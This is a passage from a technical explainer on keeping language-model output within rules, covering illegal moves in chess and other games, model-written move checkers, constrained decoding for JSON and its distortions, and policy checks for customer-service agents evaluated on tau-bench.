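That figure is a share of losses, so it doesn't show how many games Flash forfeited. But a forfeit takes four illegal answers in a row. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being illegal, this would happen on 0.16% of moves, or in about 6% of 40-move games. A model that forfeits much more often than that either makes illegal moves very frequently or repeats the same mistake when it retries. A chess columnist for The Spectator called the play in another set of games between language models "woeful", but noted that most ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

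Chess has ready-made checkers, but many other games and tasks do not, so Lou and colleagues had Flash write its own.

### Illegal moves in 2026

Larger and newer models make fewer illegal moves than Flash, but they still make some. The most recent chess figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a 28 July summary of a public leaderboard. Its figures are only a rough guide, because it omits the number of games and retries and was probably written by a chatbot (it is signed "Claude.ai").

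The leaderboard lists each model's "coherence", the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. Neither share can exceed 1, so a coherence of 0.915 means at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move. The table's last column estimates how often a move is illegal, assuming 40-move games and independent errors.

| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Illegal moves, estimated |
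|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.810 | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 0.8% |

On these figures, the problem persists among leading models as of mid-2026.

In Lou and colleagues' tests on 16 single-player games, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-5.2 make legal moves. With high reasoning effort, it made only legal moves in 14 games, while 99.94% of its moves were legal in another and 77.8% in a puzzle about jumping pegs over each other. Without reasoning, its share of legal moves fell to 60.2% in the peg puzzle and 81.1% in Minesweeper.

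*LLM Chess* found a similar gap in 2025. Models without special training for reasoning lost 72% of their games against a random player because they failed to give a valid action, compared with 24% for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 lost none of its games this way. These failures include badly formed requests as well as illegal moves.

Language models can break even simple rules. *LudoBench* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six older or smaller models on the board game Ludo, in which a player rolls a die and chooses which of four pieces to move. The prompt explained the rules but did not list the legal moves. The rate of illegal moves ranged from under 1% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat to 39% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen-Plus averaged only 4%, but its rate was 43% in positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finish.

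Of the two models that followed the rules best, Haiku concentrated on bringing pieces home, while DeepSeek-Chat preferred to bring new pieces into play. Each of the six models chose the same move as a look-ahead search program in only 40% to 46% of positions.

### How the model writes the checker

AutoHarness, which Lou and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, produces two short Python functions for each game. One takes the board as text and proposes a random legal action. The other takes the board and an action and returns whether the action is legal. In the earlier example, a correct checker would return "false" for moving the bishop from f1 to g2, because White's own pawn is there. The chess code includes a routine that finds the king and another that tests whether an enemy piece attacks a given square.

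The model improves this code by trial and error:

1. Flash reads a description of the game and writes both functions.
2. The code plays up to 1,000 steps in each of ten copies of the game. A run stops when the code crashes or the game rejects an action as illegal.
3. The system picks up to five failed steps and collects the error messages.
4. Flash receives the old code with these errors and writes a new version.
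5. A search procedure chooses which of the versions so far to revise next.

If the checker approved an action that the game then refused, both the checker and the function that proposed the action are wrong, and Flash revises both. If the checker correctly rejected the action, Flash revises only the function that proposed it.

The search keeps every version in a tree, with each revision branching off the version it came from. It chooses which version to revise next by Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each version's quality and picks the highest. Estimates tend to be higher for versions with a higher percentage of legal actions, so a version with 95% will usually be chosen before one with 70%, but the weaker version is sometimes chosen first. This helps when the better version has a flawed design that small corrections can't repair.

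Training ends when every action is legal or the time runs out. For the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used to test actual play, training took an average of 14.5 steps. Chess took the most, 64, followed by Othello with 62. The number of steps is a loose measure of difficulty because luck strongly affects the search. A longer version of chess took 16 steps, and Othello on a bigger board took two.

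Lou and colleagues ran the finished code on new games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games, with ten runs of 1,000 steps for each of 145 games. They had removed any lists of available moves from the game text so that the code could not copy them. All of the code's actions were legal.

### Three ways to use the code

An engineer can use the code to list legal moves and let the language model rank them. The model then chooses only from that list, much as it would with a mask.

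The code can also check the move the model has chosen, reject it if it is illegal, and prompt the model to choose again. Lou and colleagues used this version for most of their experiments.

Finally, Flash can write a program that plays alone, choosing moves that are both legal and good, so no language model is needed during the game. The researchers report results for the checker and for the code that plays alone, but not for the code that lists moves.

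### Results with the checker

In the two-player tests, Flash with its checker played 40 matches of each of 16 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. Flash with its checker won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without one.

Pro had no checker, so the comparison shows that a small model with a checker can beat a larger model without one. It does not show that Flash chose better moves, because the results don't separate wins by forfeit from wins by good play. The code would work equally well with Pro, so a match in which both models used it would have shown which one chose better moves.

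The single-player games have scores from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages over 16 games.

| Player | Average score | Attempts per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with checker | 0.745 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 0.844 | 5 |
| Code alone | 0.870 | 20 |

Two games account for about two-thirds of the checker's improvement over plain Flash. In the peg puzzle, Flash's score rose from 0.325 to 0.782, and in Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way, it rose from 0.688 to 1. Without the checker, Flash made many illegal moves in both games, so the checker could help a lot.

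Some of the other changes are probably due to chance. In Lights Out, Flash made no illegal moves even without the checker, yet its score rose from 0.730 to 0.840. In a game about choosing between slot machines, its share of legal moves hardly changed, but its score fell from 0.398 to 0.208. The checker had almost nothing to reject in these games, so the differences show how much an average of 20 attempts can vary.

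### Code that plays alone

To train code that plays without a model, Lou and colleagues changed the score that guides the search. A program that makes an illegal move gets 0. Otherwise it gets

0.5 + 0.5r,

where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. A program that plays legally but earns nothing therefore gets 0.5, more than any program that breaks the rules. Training took 89 steps on average, about six times as many as for the checkers.

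The resulting programs averaged 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. But GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in only three, with eight ties. The programs' lead comes from the peg puzzle, where they scored 1 and GPT-5.2, which made many illegal moves, scored 0.429. Without that puzzle, GPT-5.2 would lead 0.872 to 0.861. GPT-5.2 also had only five attempts at each game because of the cost.

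The difference in cost is much clearer. The experiments with the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the finished programs cost almost nothing.

Lou and colleagues did not try this approach on two-player games. To play those well, a program usually has to consider the opponent's possible replies, so it needs code for more of the game than which moves are legal.

### Why passing the tests is not proof

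With no errors in 10,000 test actions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. That would be low enough for most purposes, but this bound applies only to actions like those tested. The code generated the test actions, but in real use it has to check actions generated by the language model.

This difference may explain a conflict in the results. Lou and colleagues write that the code prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games, but Flash still made illegal moves in seven of the 16 single-player games when it played them with its checker. Its rate of illegal moves reached 3.4% in the fifteen puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The programs that played alone made no illegal moves.

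If the loop ran until the checker approved a move, the checker must have approved some illegal moves. If it stopped after a fixed number of tries, some illegal moves may have been played because the tries ran out. Either way, the model and checker together were not a sound rule layer.

A checker can also be too strict. The training procedure revises the code only when the game rejects an action, so a checker that rules out some legal moves can still reach a perfect score. For example, a chess program that proposed only pawn and knight moves would make no illegal moves as long as one of those was available, so training would rarely revise it.

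A checker could, for example, reject castling even when it is legal. Castling is allowed only if neither the king nor the rook has moved before, and a diagram of the board does not show that. Unless the text also includes the earlier moves, code that must never make an illegal move has to rule out castling entirely, and the language model would lose a useful move. Lou and colleagues do not report how many legal moves their checkers reject.

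The method also depends on having a program that already enforces the rules. TextArena contained a correct one for every game, and the language model used its error messages to improve the new code. An engineer with access to such a program could use it directly as the rule layer. Learning a copy makes sense when the original can't be accessed directly, for example because it runs on another company's server, or when calling it is slow. But the model has to break the rules to discover them, which is harmless in a practice game but might do harm in a system where every attempt has consequences.

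The researchers excluded nine games in which players write free text, such as the party games Mafia and Codenames. They used separate code for each game and each variant, so the results don't show whether a checker for one version would work on another. They also didn't run a fine-tuned model for comparison.

### Writing the whole game as code

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind and including several members of the earlier team, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a complete simulation of each game, not just a checker. The code lists the legal moves, updates the board after each one, checks whether the game is over and calculates the score.

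Gemini received the written rules and records of five games between random players. The system turned each recorded step into a test in which Gemini's code had to reproduce the next position, the reward and the legal moves. These tests can expose a checker that is too strict, which AutoHarness's training does not directly test for. When a test failed, Gemini received the error and revised the code, up to 500 times.

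A planner then used the simulation to choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and favours the moves that lead to the best results. The planner played out 1,000 continuations per move and did not need the language model during the game.

Planning requires more of the code than checking does. A mistake in the scoring rules would not stop a checker from blocking illegal moves, but it could make a planner choose moves that lead to the wrong result. Lou and colleagues consider a full simulation too laborious for complex games when a simpler strategy would do, and note that it doesn't use the language model's strategic ability.

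The table compares how the generated code did on the five recorded games and on new ones. The researchers invented generalised chess and Hand of War. In Hand of War, bargaining and gin rummy, some information is hidden from the players.

| Game | Tests passed in training | Correct on new steps | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised chess | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Backgammon | 100% | 99.9% | 17 |
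| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of War | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% | 500 |

The code for Hand of War passed every training test but was wrong on almost 2% of the new steps. Using this code, the planner lost 118 of 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 of them by forfeit.

Whether such errors appear can depend heavily on the opponent. In gin rummy, the planner forfeited at most 1% of its games against Gemini but 94% against an identical planner that had the true rules. Gemini itself forfeited nearly every game it played against the planner, so the faulty parts of the code may never have run. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the complicated scoring at the end of a hand was the hardest part to program.

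In games with no hidden information, the method worked well. The planner with generated code beat Gemini in all 200 games of generalised chess, but 189 of those wins were forfeits. Gemini had no list of legal moves, and a forfeit could result from a program error or a missed time limit as well as an illegal move. In backgammon, Gemini forfeited every game.

The planner won 182 of 200 games of generalised tic-tac-toe, which is a better test of playing strength because neither side forfeited. In generalised chess, the planner using the generated code won 67 games, lost 60 and drew 73 against the planner using the true rules, which suggests that the generated code worked about as well as the true rules.

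### Putting the legal moves in the prompt

A program that can list the legal moves can also include them in the model's prompt, without checking the model's answer. *ChessArena* tested the effect of this using 1,000 chess positions. The table shows how often each model chose a legal move and how often it chose one of Stockfish's top three moves.

| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
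|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 99.1% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |

The list helps weak models most. With it, Qwen3-8B goes from almost always making illegal moves to almost always making legal ones. But even with the list, Qwen finds a top-three move no more often than a player who picks legal moves at random, which is 14.8% of the time.

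For the three strongest models in the table, the list prevented many illegal moves but lowered the share of top-three moves by about three percentage points each. These drops could be due to chance, and o3 improved with the list when it had to follow the game from the moves alone. Still, a mask could not lower this share, whereas a list of 30 moves might, by drawing the model towards moves it would not otherwise have considered. Tang's fine-tuned chess model also did worse when the prompt contained such a list.

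In complete games, where an illegal move can cost the game, the list seems to help strong models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1,819 with the list and 1,616 without it, and GPT-4.1 was rated 1,686 with it and 1,623 without. The uncertainty is large, since Gemini played only 18 games with the list and 28 without.

How a model receives the list of legal moves can matter as much as whether it receives one. *LLM Chess* normally required models to request the list, but also tested them with the list always in the prompt and with no list. The scores below come from 30 games per setting against a random player, and a score of 50 means equal wins and losses.

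| Legal moves | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| On request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Not available | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini clearly depended on the list of moves. o4-mini scored highest with the list already in the prompt, and it did better with no list than when it could request one. Requesting the moves may have hurt o4-mini more than not having them, though 30 games are too few to be sure.

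*ChessBench* reports that giving a version of Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The paper presents this as evidence that the model's main weakness is working out which moves are legal. That may be partly right, but even with the list, the model gave an illegal move 27% of the time. Most of the older models in *ChessArena* did so less than 5% of the time. A problem with the answer format could explain some of the difference.

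*ChessArena* also tested the list of legal moves on its chess-trained version of Qwen3-8B, which had received rewards for correct format, legal moves and good moves. Without the list in the prompt, training raised the model's share of legal moves from 9.8% to 87.6%. With the list, training raised its share of top-three moves from 13.4% to 40.2% but lowered its share of legal moves from 96.2% to 92.9%, so it still chose an illegal move in about 7% of positions. A program that has already produced the list can check the model's answer against it with almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to give the model the list without checking its answer.

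## Enforcing a format while text is being generated

Software often has to read a language model's answer, so the answer must come in a fixed format. The most common format is JSON, which labels each value with a name, as in {"value": 8}. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of each value. An answer that breaks the schema can stop the program reading it, much as an illegal move can end a chess game.

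OpenAI combined training with constrained decoding, which masks tokens while the model writes. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched the schema 93% of the time on an internal benchmark. Adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40%, though the two models differ in much more than this training.

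If each answer is valid 93% of the time and errors are independent, a program that needs ten valid answers in a row would get them about 48% of the time. OpenAI concluded that training alone was not reliable enough for developers. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many schemas the benchmark contained.

### From a schema to a mask

OpenAI's system converts each schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are legal. It uses context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves and can therefore match brackets nested to any depth. The grammar then acts as a rule layer:

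1. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next in a legal output.
2. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest.
3. The program draws a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Suppose the schema requires a single number called "value", and the model has written `{"value":` so far. The mask then rules out a quotation mark, which would begin text instead of a number, but allows every digit. It raises the probabilities of right and wrong digits by the same factor, as it does with good and bad chess moves.

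*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described this method and noted that it did not work with commercial services that hide the model's probabilities. OpenAI's feature avoids this problem because the company applies the mask on its own servers. In 2024, the first request with a new schema typically took up to 10 seconds longer, or up to a minute for complex schemas, because the system had to process the grammar.

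The guarantee does not hold if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit before closing the last bracket. OpenAI also supported only part of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares six constrained-decoding systems on 10,000 real schemas. It measures speed and output quality separately from the range of constraints each system covers.

### Training and masking in newer tests

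In *STAGE*, Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) compared training with an external rule layer on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model had to read a report and copy its data into JSON. They trained one copy on 18,560 examples and ran the untrained model with a mask from XGrammar, a constrained-decoding program.

| Qwen3-4B | Answer fits the schema | Entire answer correct | Individual values correct |
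|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no mask | 91.2% | 38.0% | 68.8% |
| Change with mask | +3.1 points | −4.1 points | −2.2 points |
| Change after training | +7.1 points | +36.2 points | +21.9 points |

Training taught the model which data to copy, which a mask cannot do because it only removes tokens. More surprisingly, training also improved the format more than the mask did. A mask should bring the first column to 100%, but it did not, perhaps partly because some answers ran out of space. XGrammar could not process 53 of the 851 test schemas, so the mask's results exclude them. The mask also increased the typical response time by about 9%.

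The test examples came from the same process as the training examples, which favours the trained model. On another team's benchmark, its score on the strictest measure still rose from 51.9% to 62.2%. But when Ahn and colleagues trained the same model on three other datasets, the share of answers that fit the schema fell by 6.8, 16.2 and 47.9 points.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also shows that models can get the format right and the values wrong. All 21 models it tested passed its JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. For three models, the benchmark compared results when the schema was only in the prompt with results when the provider also enforced it. Enforcement raised the pass rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 86.0% to 95.6% and that of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 77.3% to 86.9%. The rate for GPT-5.4 fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, a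 difference of seven answers out of 115. The share of correct values changed by at most 3.3 points. Developers therefore can't expect OpenAI's 100% from every provider and schema.

A mask can make answers much more accurate when format errors are the main problem. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted Qwen2.5-7B to the names of tools that existed. The model then chose the right tool 78.1% of the time, up from 49.5%.

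### How a token mask distorts the model's choices

A token mask checks whether a legal output is still possible, but not how likely the model is to write one, so masking can change which legal outputs appear.

Suppose an output starts with A or B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. The probability that the rest of the output is legal is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. If the model generates text without constraints, 0.9% of its outputs are legal and start with A (0.9 × 0.01), and 9% are legal and start with B (0.1 × 0.9). About 9% of the legal outputs therefore start with A (0.009 / 0.099).

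With a token mask, 90% of outputs start with A. Both first tokens can lead to a legal output, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. Once the model has written A, the mask forces a continuation that the model would otherwise produce only 1% of the time. Generating whole outputs and rejecting the illegal ones gives the correct share of 9%, but it takes an average of about ten samples to get each legal output.

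The same thing can happen in chess if the model writes a move as a starting square and then a destination. Suppose White has opened with the king's pawn, and for White's next move the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the knight's square, b1, and 0.1 to the bishop's square, f1. After b1, it gives 0.99 to d2, which White's own pawn occupies, and a total of 0.01 to the knight's legal destinations, a3 and c3. After f1, it gives a total of 0.9 to legal destinations. With a token mask, the model would move the knight 90% of the time, whereas with reject and retry it would move the bishop 91% of the time.

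The distortion did not arise in the earlier bishop example because the starting square was already fixed and only one token remained. A chess program can also avoid it by computing the probability of each complete legal move and applying the mask to whole moves instead of to individual tokens. A JSON document usually has far too many legal versions to compute the probability of each one.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct probability of the next token t as

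q(t) = p(t) × c(t) / Σ p(u) × c(u),

where p(t) is the model's own probability for t, c(t) is the chance that the model would finish with a legal output if it wrote freely after t, and the sum runs over all tokens u. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. Masking replaces every c above zero with 1. Computing c exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all legal continuations.

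Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With a grammar that allowed only 00000 or a 1 followed by any four binary digits, only 30% did. The model started with 0 about half of the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000. The mask also ended every string after five digits, even if the model would otherwise have continued, which may explain why many strings that began with 1 ended in 0.

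*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends this analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having one model draft several tokens and another check them.

### Reducing the distortion

Park and colleagues propose a method called ASAp that estimates c from earlier outputs. It starts as an ordinary token mask and records how much probability the mask removed at each point. In the example, a single output that starts with A reduces A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009. B's weight is still 0.1, so the next output has an 8.3% chance of starting with A. After an output that starts with B, B's weight falls to 0.09 and the chance of A rises to the correct 9.1%.

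Real outputs branch at many more points. The researchers drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks, and on some tasks the distribution hardly improved. On one programming task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct outputs and the ordinary mask produced 12. On another, where ASAp learned slowly, it produced 69 and the mask produced 363. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's relative probabilities for legal outputs, which helps if the model tends to give correct ones higher probability.

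Plain rejection avoids the distortion but can be extremely slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to generate test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 outputs were legal. Their alternative starts with one masked output and revises it repeatedly. At each step, the program cuts the output at some point, uses the model to rewrite the rest under the mask, and decides at random whether to keep the new version. A version is more likely to be kept if it has a high probability under the model but is rarely produced with the mask.

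In the example, a program that rewrites the whole output at each step always accepts a switch from A to B, but accepts a switch from B to A only once in 90 proposals on average. A's share falls from 90% towards 9%, but is still about 34% after ten steps. Running more steps reduces the remaining distortion but takes more computation.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes rejection sampling faster. Its method, CARS, lets the model write freely and discards illegal outputs, but it also finds all the tokens that the grammar would have forbidden along the way and excludes them from later tries. The legal outputs always have the correct distribution. If the first output in the example starts with A, CARS rules out all of A's illegal continuations at once. When each continuation is a single token, it needs about two tries on average instead of ten.

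They tested the method on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had to translate into database queries.

| Method | Correct queries | Outputs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain reject and retry | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Repeated revision, ten steps | 56.9% | 10.00 |

The model and grammar were the same in every row, so the gap of about five points suggests that the distortion can make answers worse as well as less typical of the model. The other three methods differ by no more than the variation between runs. CARS works less well when an error late in the output rules out only a tiny part of the possibilities. On one set of database test files, it could not produce 100 legal outputs in 2,000 tries with either of two Qwen models.

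*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes a method that, after an error, goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain. This is a compromise between an ordinary mask, which goes back one token, and ASAp, which returns to the beginning of the text.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model called SHIM before generation starts. They draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, record which ones are legal, and use these records to train SHIM to estimate c from the parser's current state and the next token. As the language model writes, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by its estimate of c. The mask still blocks illegal tokens, so the correction cannot make an output illegal.

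KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. On average, the best versions of SHIM had a KL divergence from the correct distribution that was four to five times lower than the mask's. They took at most 1.25 times as long as the mask, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. In a small test, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first legal output. However, SHIM's estimates are only approximate, and it needs examples of legal outputs, which can be rare. Only 2 in 500 outputs were legal for the database files, and at that rate 1,000 outputs would contain about four legal ones.

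*GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the language model with the mask applied. The rewards depend on complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid an allowed token that leads to a poor ending. But like the masked agents in the strategy game, the model may still need the mask after training.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a set format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt as well as enforcing it with a mask. Many researchers blamed the mask for the worse reasoning, but the request could do harm by itself.

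Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026) tested the same prompts with and without a mask to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open models answered mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. Their average accuracy was 61.5% when they could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. The mask raised the share of answers in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

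Asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy by changing how much reasoning the model writes down. 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones. Correct answers most often became wrong where the format had changed their length the most, whether it made them longer or shorter.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's score in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases about how to proceed instead of calculating. It did not have this problem with a mask for JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON, in which case the mask worked well only for the format the model already knew.

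*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that the same prompting technique can severely harm weaker models while leaving strong ones unaffected. It also cites a causal analysis in which format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that a mask cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer all stay the same. Their proof compares the probability of the correct answer with and without a mask:

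p(correct with mask) = p(correct without mask) / Z.

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step of the correct answer, multiplied across all steps. Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer rises or stays the same, provided that the grammar allows that answer.

This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues describe. In the example with A and B, suppose each has one legal continuation and the correct answer starts with B. The model writes the correct answer with a probability of 0.09 without a mask and 0.10 with one, so the mask helps slightly. Reject and retry would return it 91% of the time. The proof compares the mask with a single unmasked try, in which every illegal output counts as wrong, so it does not show that a mask is the best way to obtain a legal answer.

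The two teams also score answers differently. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer even from badly formatted output, so fixing the format with a mask adds little to the score. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement about whether masks help.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names. The models first reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer with or without a mask. The mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Besides enforcing the format, it excluded answers that could not be valid for the task, so part of the gain may come from this extra information.

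The proof does not cover a mask that also restricts the model's reasoning. Such a mask may remove good lines of reasoning along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its effect is unpredictable. An engineer can avoid this risk by constraining only the final answer.

The simplest method is to call the model twice, first for an unconstrained answer and then for a formatted copy. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with single-pass output and reduced it in two. Calling the model twice roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but reduced it in 11. Another method needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it writes a special marker, and the program then switches on the mask that enforces the format.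 To guarantee the format, the program also needs a rule for answers in which the marker never appears.

OpenAI's announcement suggests putting the reasoning in a separate JSON field, which comes before the answer in its example. The model can then reason before answering, but it still has to write the reasoning inside the JSON. In the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77.0% with such a field and 89.9% when it reasoned freely and a masked second step extracted the answer. Qwen3-8B did better with the JSON field, averaging 78.4% compared with 72.4% for the two-step method.

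## Company rules for customer-service agents

When a company connects a language model to its booking system, the model can talk to customers, change reservations and return money. Such a model is called an agent, and the functions it can call are its tools. A tool call can be correctly formed JSON and still request a refund that the company does not allow. Engineers usually put the company rules in the prompt, which makes a wrong refund less likely but cannot rule one out.

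For customer-service agents, the rule layer applies reject and retry to tool calls. If the rules forbid a call, the layer returns an error before anything reaches the booking system, and the agent can try something else. But company rules are written in prose, and usually no program already enforces them. The games for which Gemini wrote checkers did have such a program.

### Which rules a program can check

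Suppose an airline gives its agent four rules:

1. No refund more than 24 hours after booking.
2. Ask the customer to confirm before issuing a refund.
3. Refund the customer if they were treated unfairly.
4. State the refund terms whenever you quote a price.

A customer who booked at 9:00 on Monday asks for a refund at 8:00 on Tuesday. For rule 1, the program reads the booking time, calculates that 23 hours have passed and allows the refund. At 10:00, 25 hours would have passed and the program would block the refund. The program has to read the time from the database, because if it relied on the agent's statement, an agent could unlock any refund by writing "booked this morning".

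If the booking time is missing, a refund rule coded as a ban ("block if the booking is more than 24 hours old") lets the refund through, because the program cannot establish that the booking is too old. The same rule coded as a requirement ("allow only if the booking is at most 24 hours old") blocks it. For this reason, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system for translating written rules into checks that favours requirements for confirmations and authorisations.

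Rule 2 depends on the conversation. "Go ahead" and "fine, do it" are confirmations, but "yes, but what about my bags?" may not be. A keyword search will get some of these wrong. A confirmation button avoids the problem because it leaves a record that a program can read. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counts a confirmation only once, and only for the exact action the customer approved.

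Rule 3 requires a judgement. A program can look up how late a flight was, but not whether the airline treated the customer unfairly. The airline could replace the rule with "refund if we moved the departure by more than two hours", which is easy to code but doesn't cover a customer whom the staff insulted. Rule 3 also requires an action, and a layer that only blocks actions cannot make the agent issue a refund. Rules 1 and 3 conflict when a badly treated customer writes after 30 hours. The written rules leave this conflict unresolved, but a programmer has to decide which one takes priority.

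Rule 4 is about what the agent says, so there may be no tool call to check.

| Rule | Rule layer on actions | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour limit | Blocks every late refund if the booking time is correct | Makes late refunds rarer, and a program can label the examples |
| Confirmation | Reliable with a button, but has to interpret free text | Makes skipped confirmations rarer, but someone must label unclear replies |
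| Unfair treatment | Cannot decide, but can send the case to a person | Can teach the agent to imitate past decisions, including bad ones |
| Refund terms | Does not see the message | Makes missing terms rarer |

Training can influence all four kinds of behaviour, but a trained model takes longer to update than a rule layer. If the airline extends the limit to 48 hours, an engineer changes one number in the rule layer, whereas a model trained on the old limit needs new training.

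### How tau-bench scores an agent

Researchers often test customer-service agents on tau-bench, a family of tests from the company Sierra. The original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), gives an agent a database, tools and a document of company rules. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each designed so that only one final state of the database is correct under the rules. The agent passes if it leaves the database in that state and includes any required information in its messages, such as a refund amount.

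Because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, the tests also report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts has a pass^1 of 0.6. Its pass^2 is 0.3, because only three of the ten possible pairs contain two successes. The measure is stricter than the one for chess puzzles that counts a position as solved if any of ten tries is right.

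Sierra released a second version in June 2025 that added telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer can also use tools in these tasks. A third version, released in March 2026, added banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Banking is much harder, and the top model on Sierra's leaderboard, GPT-5.5, had a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Artificial Analysis, which runs the banking tasks in its own set-up, lists higher scores for other models, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% and Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, since scores at the banking tasks' launch reached only about 40% even when the agent received those documents directly.

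These scores do not count rule violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the rules by not asking for confirmation and still pass if it issues the correct return. An agent can also fail without breaking any rules. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes an airline conversation that was marked as faulty because the agent called a nonexistent tool, even though it followed all the airline's rules.

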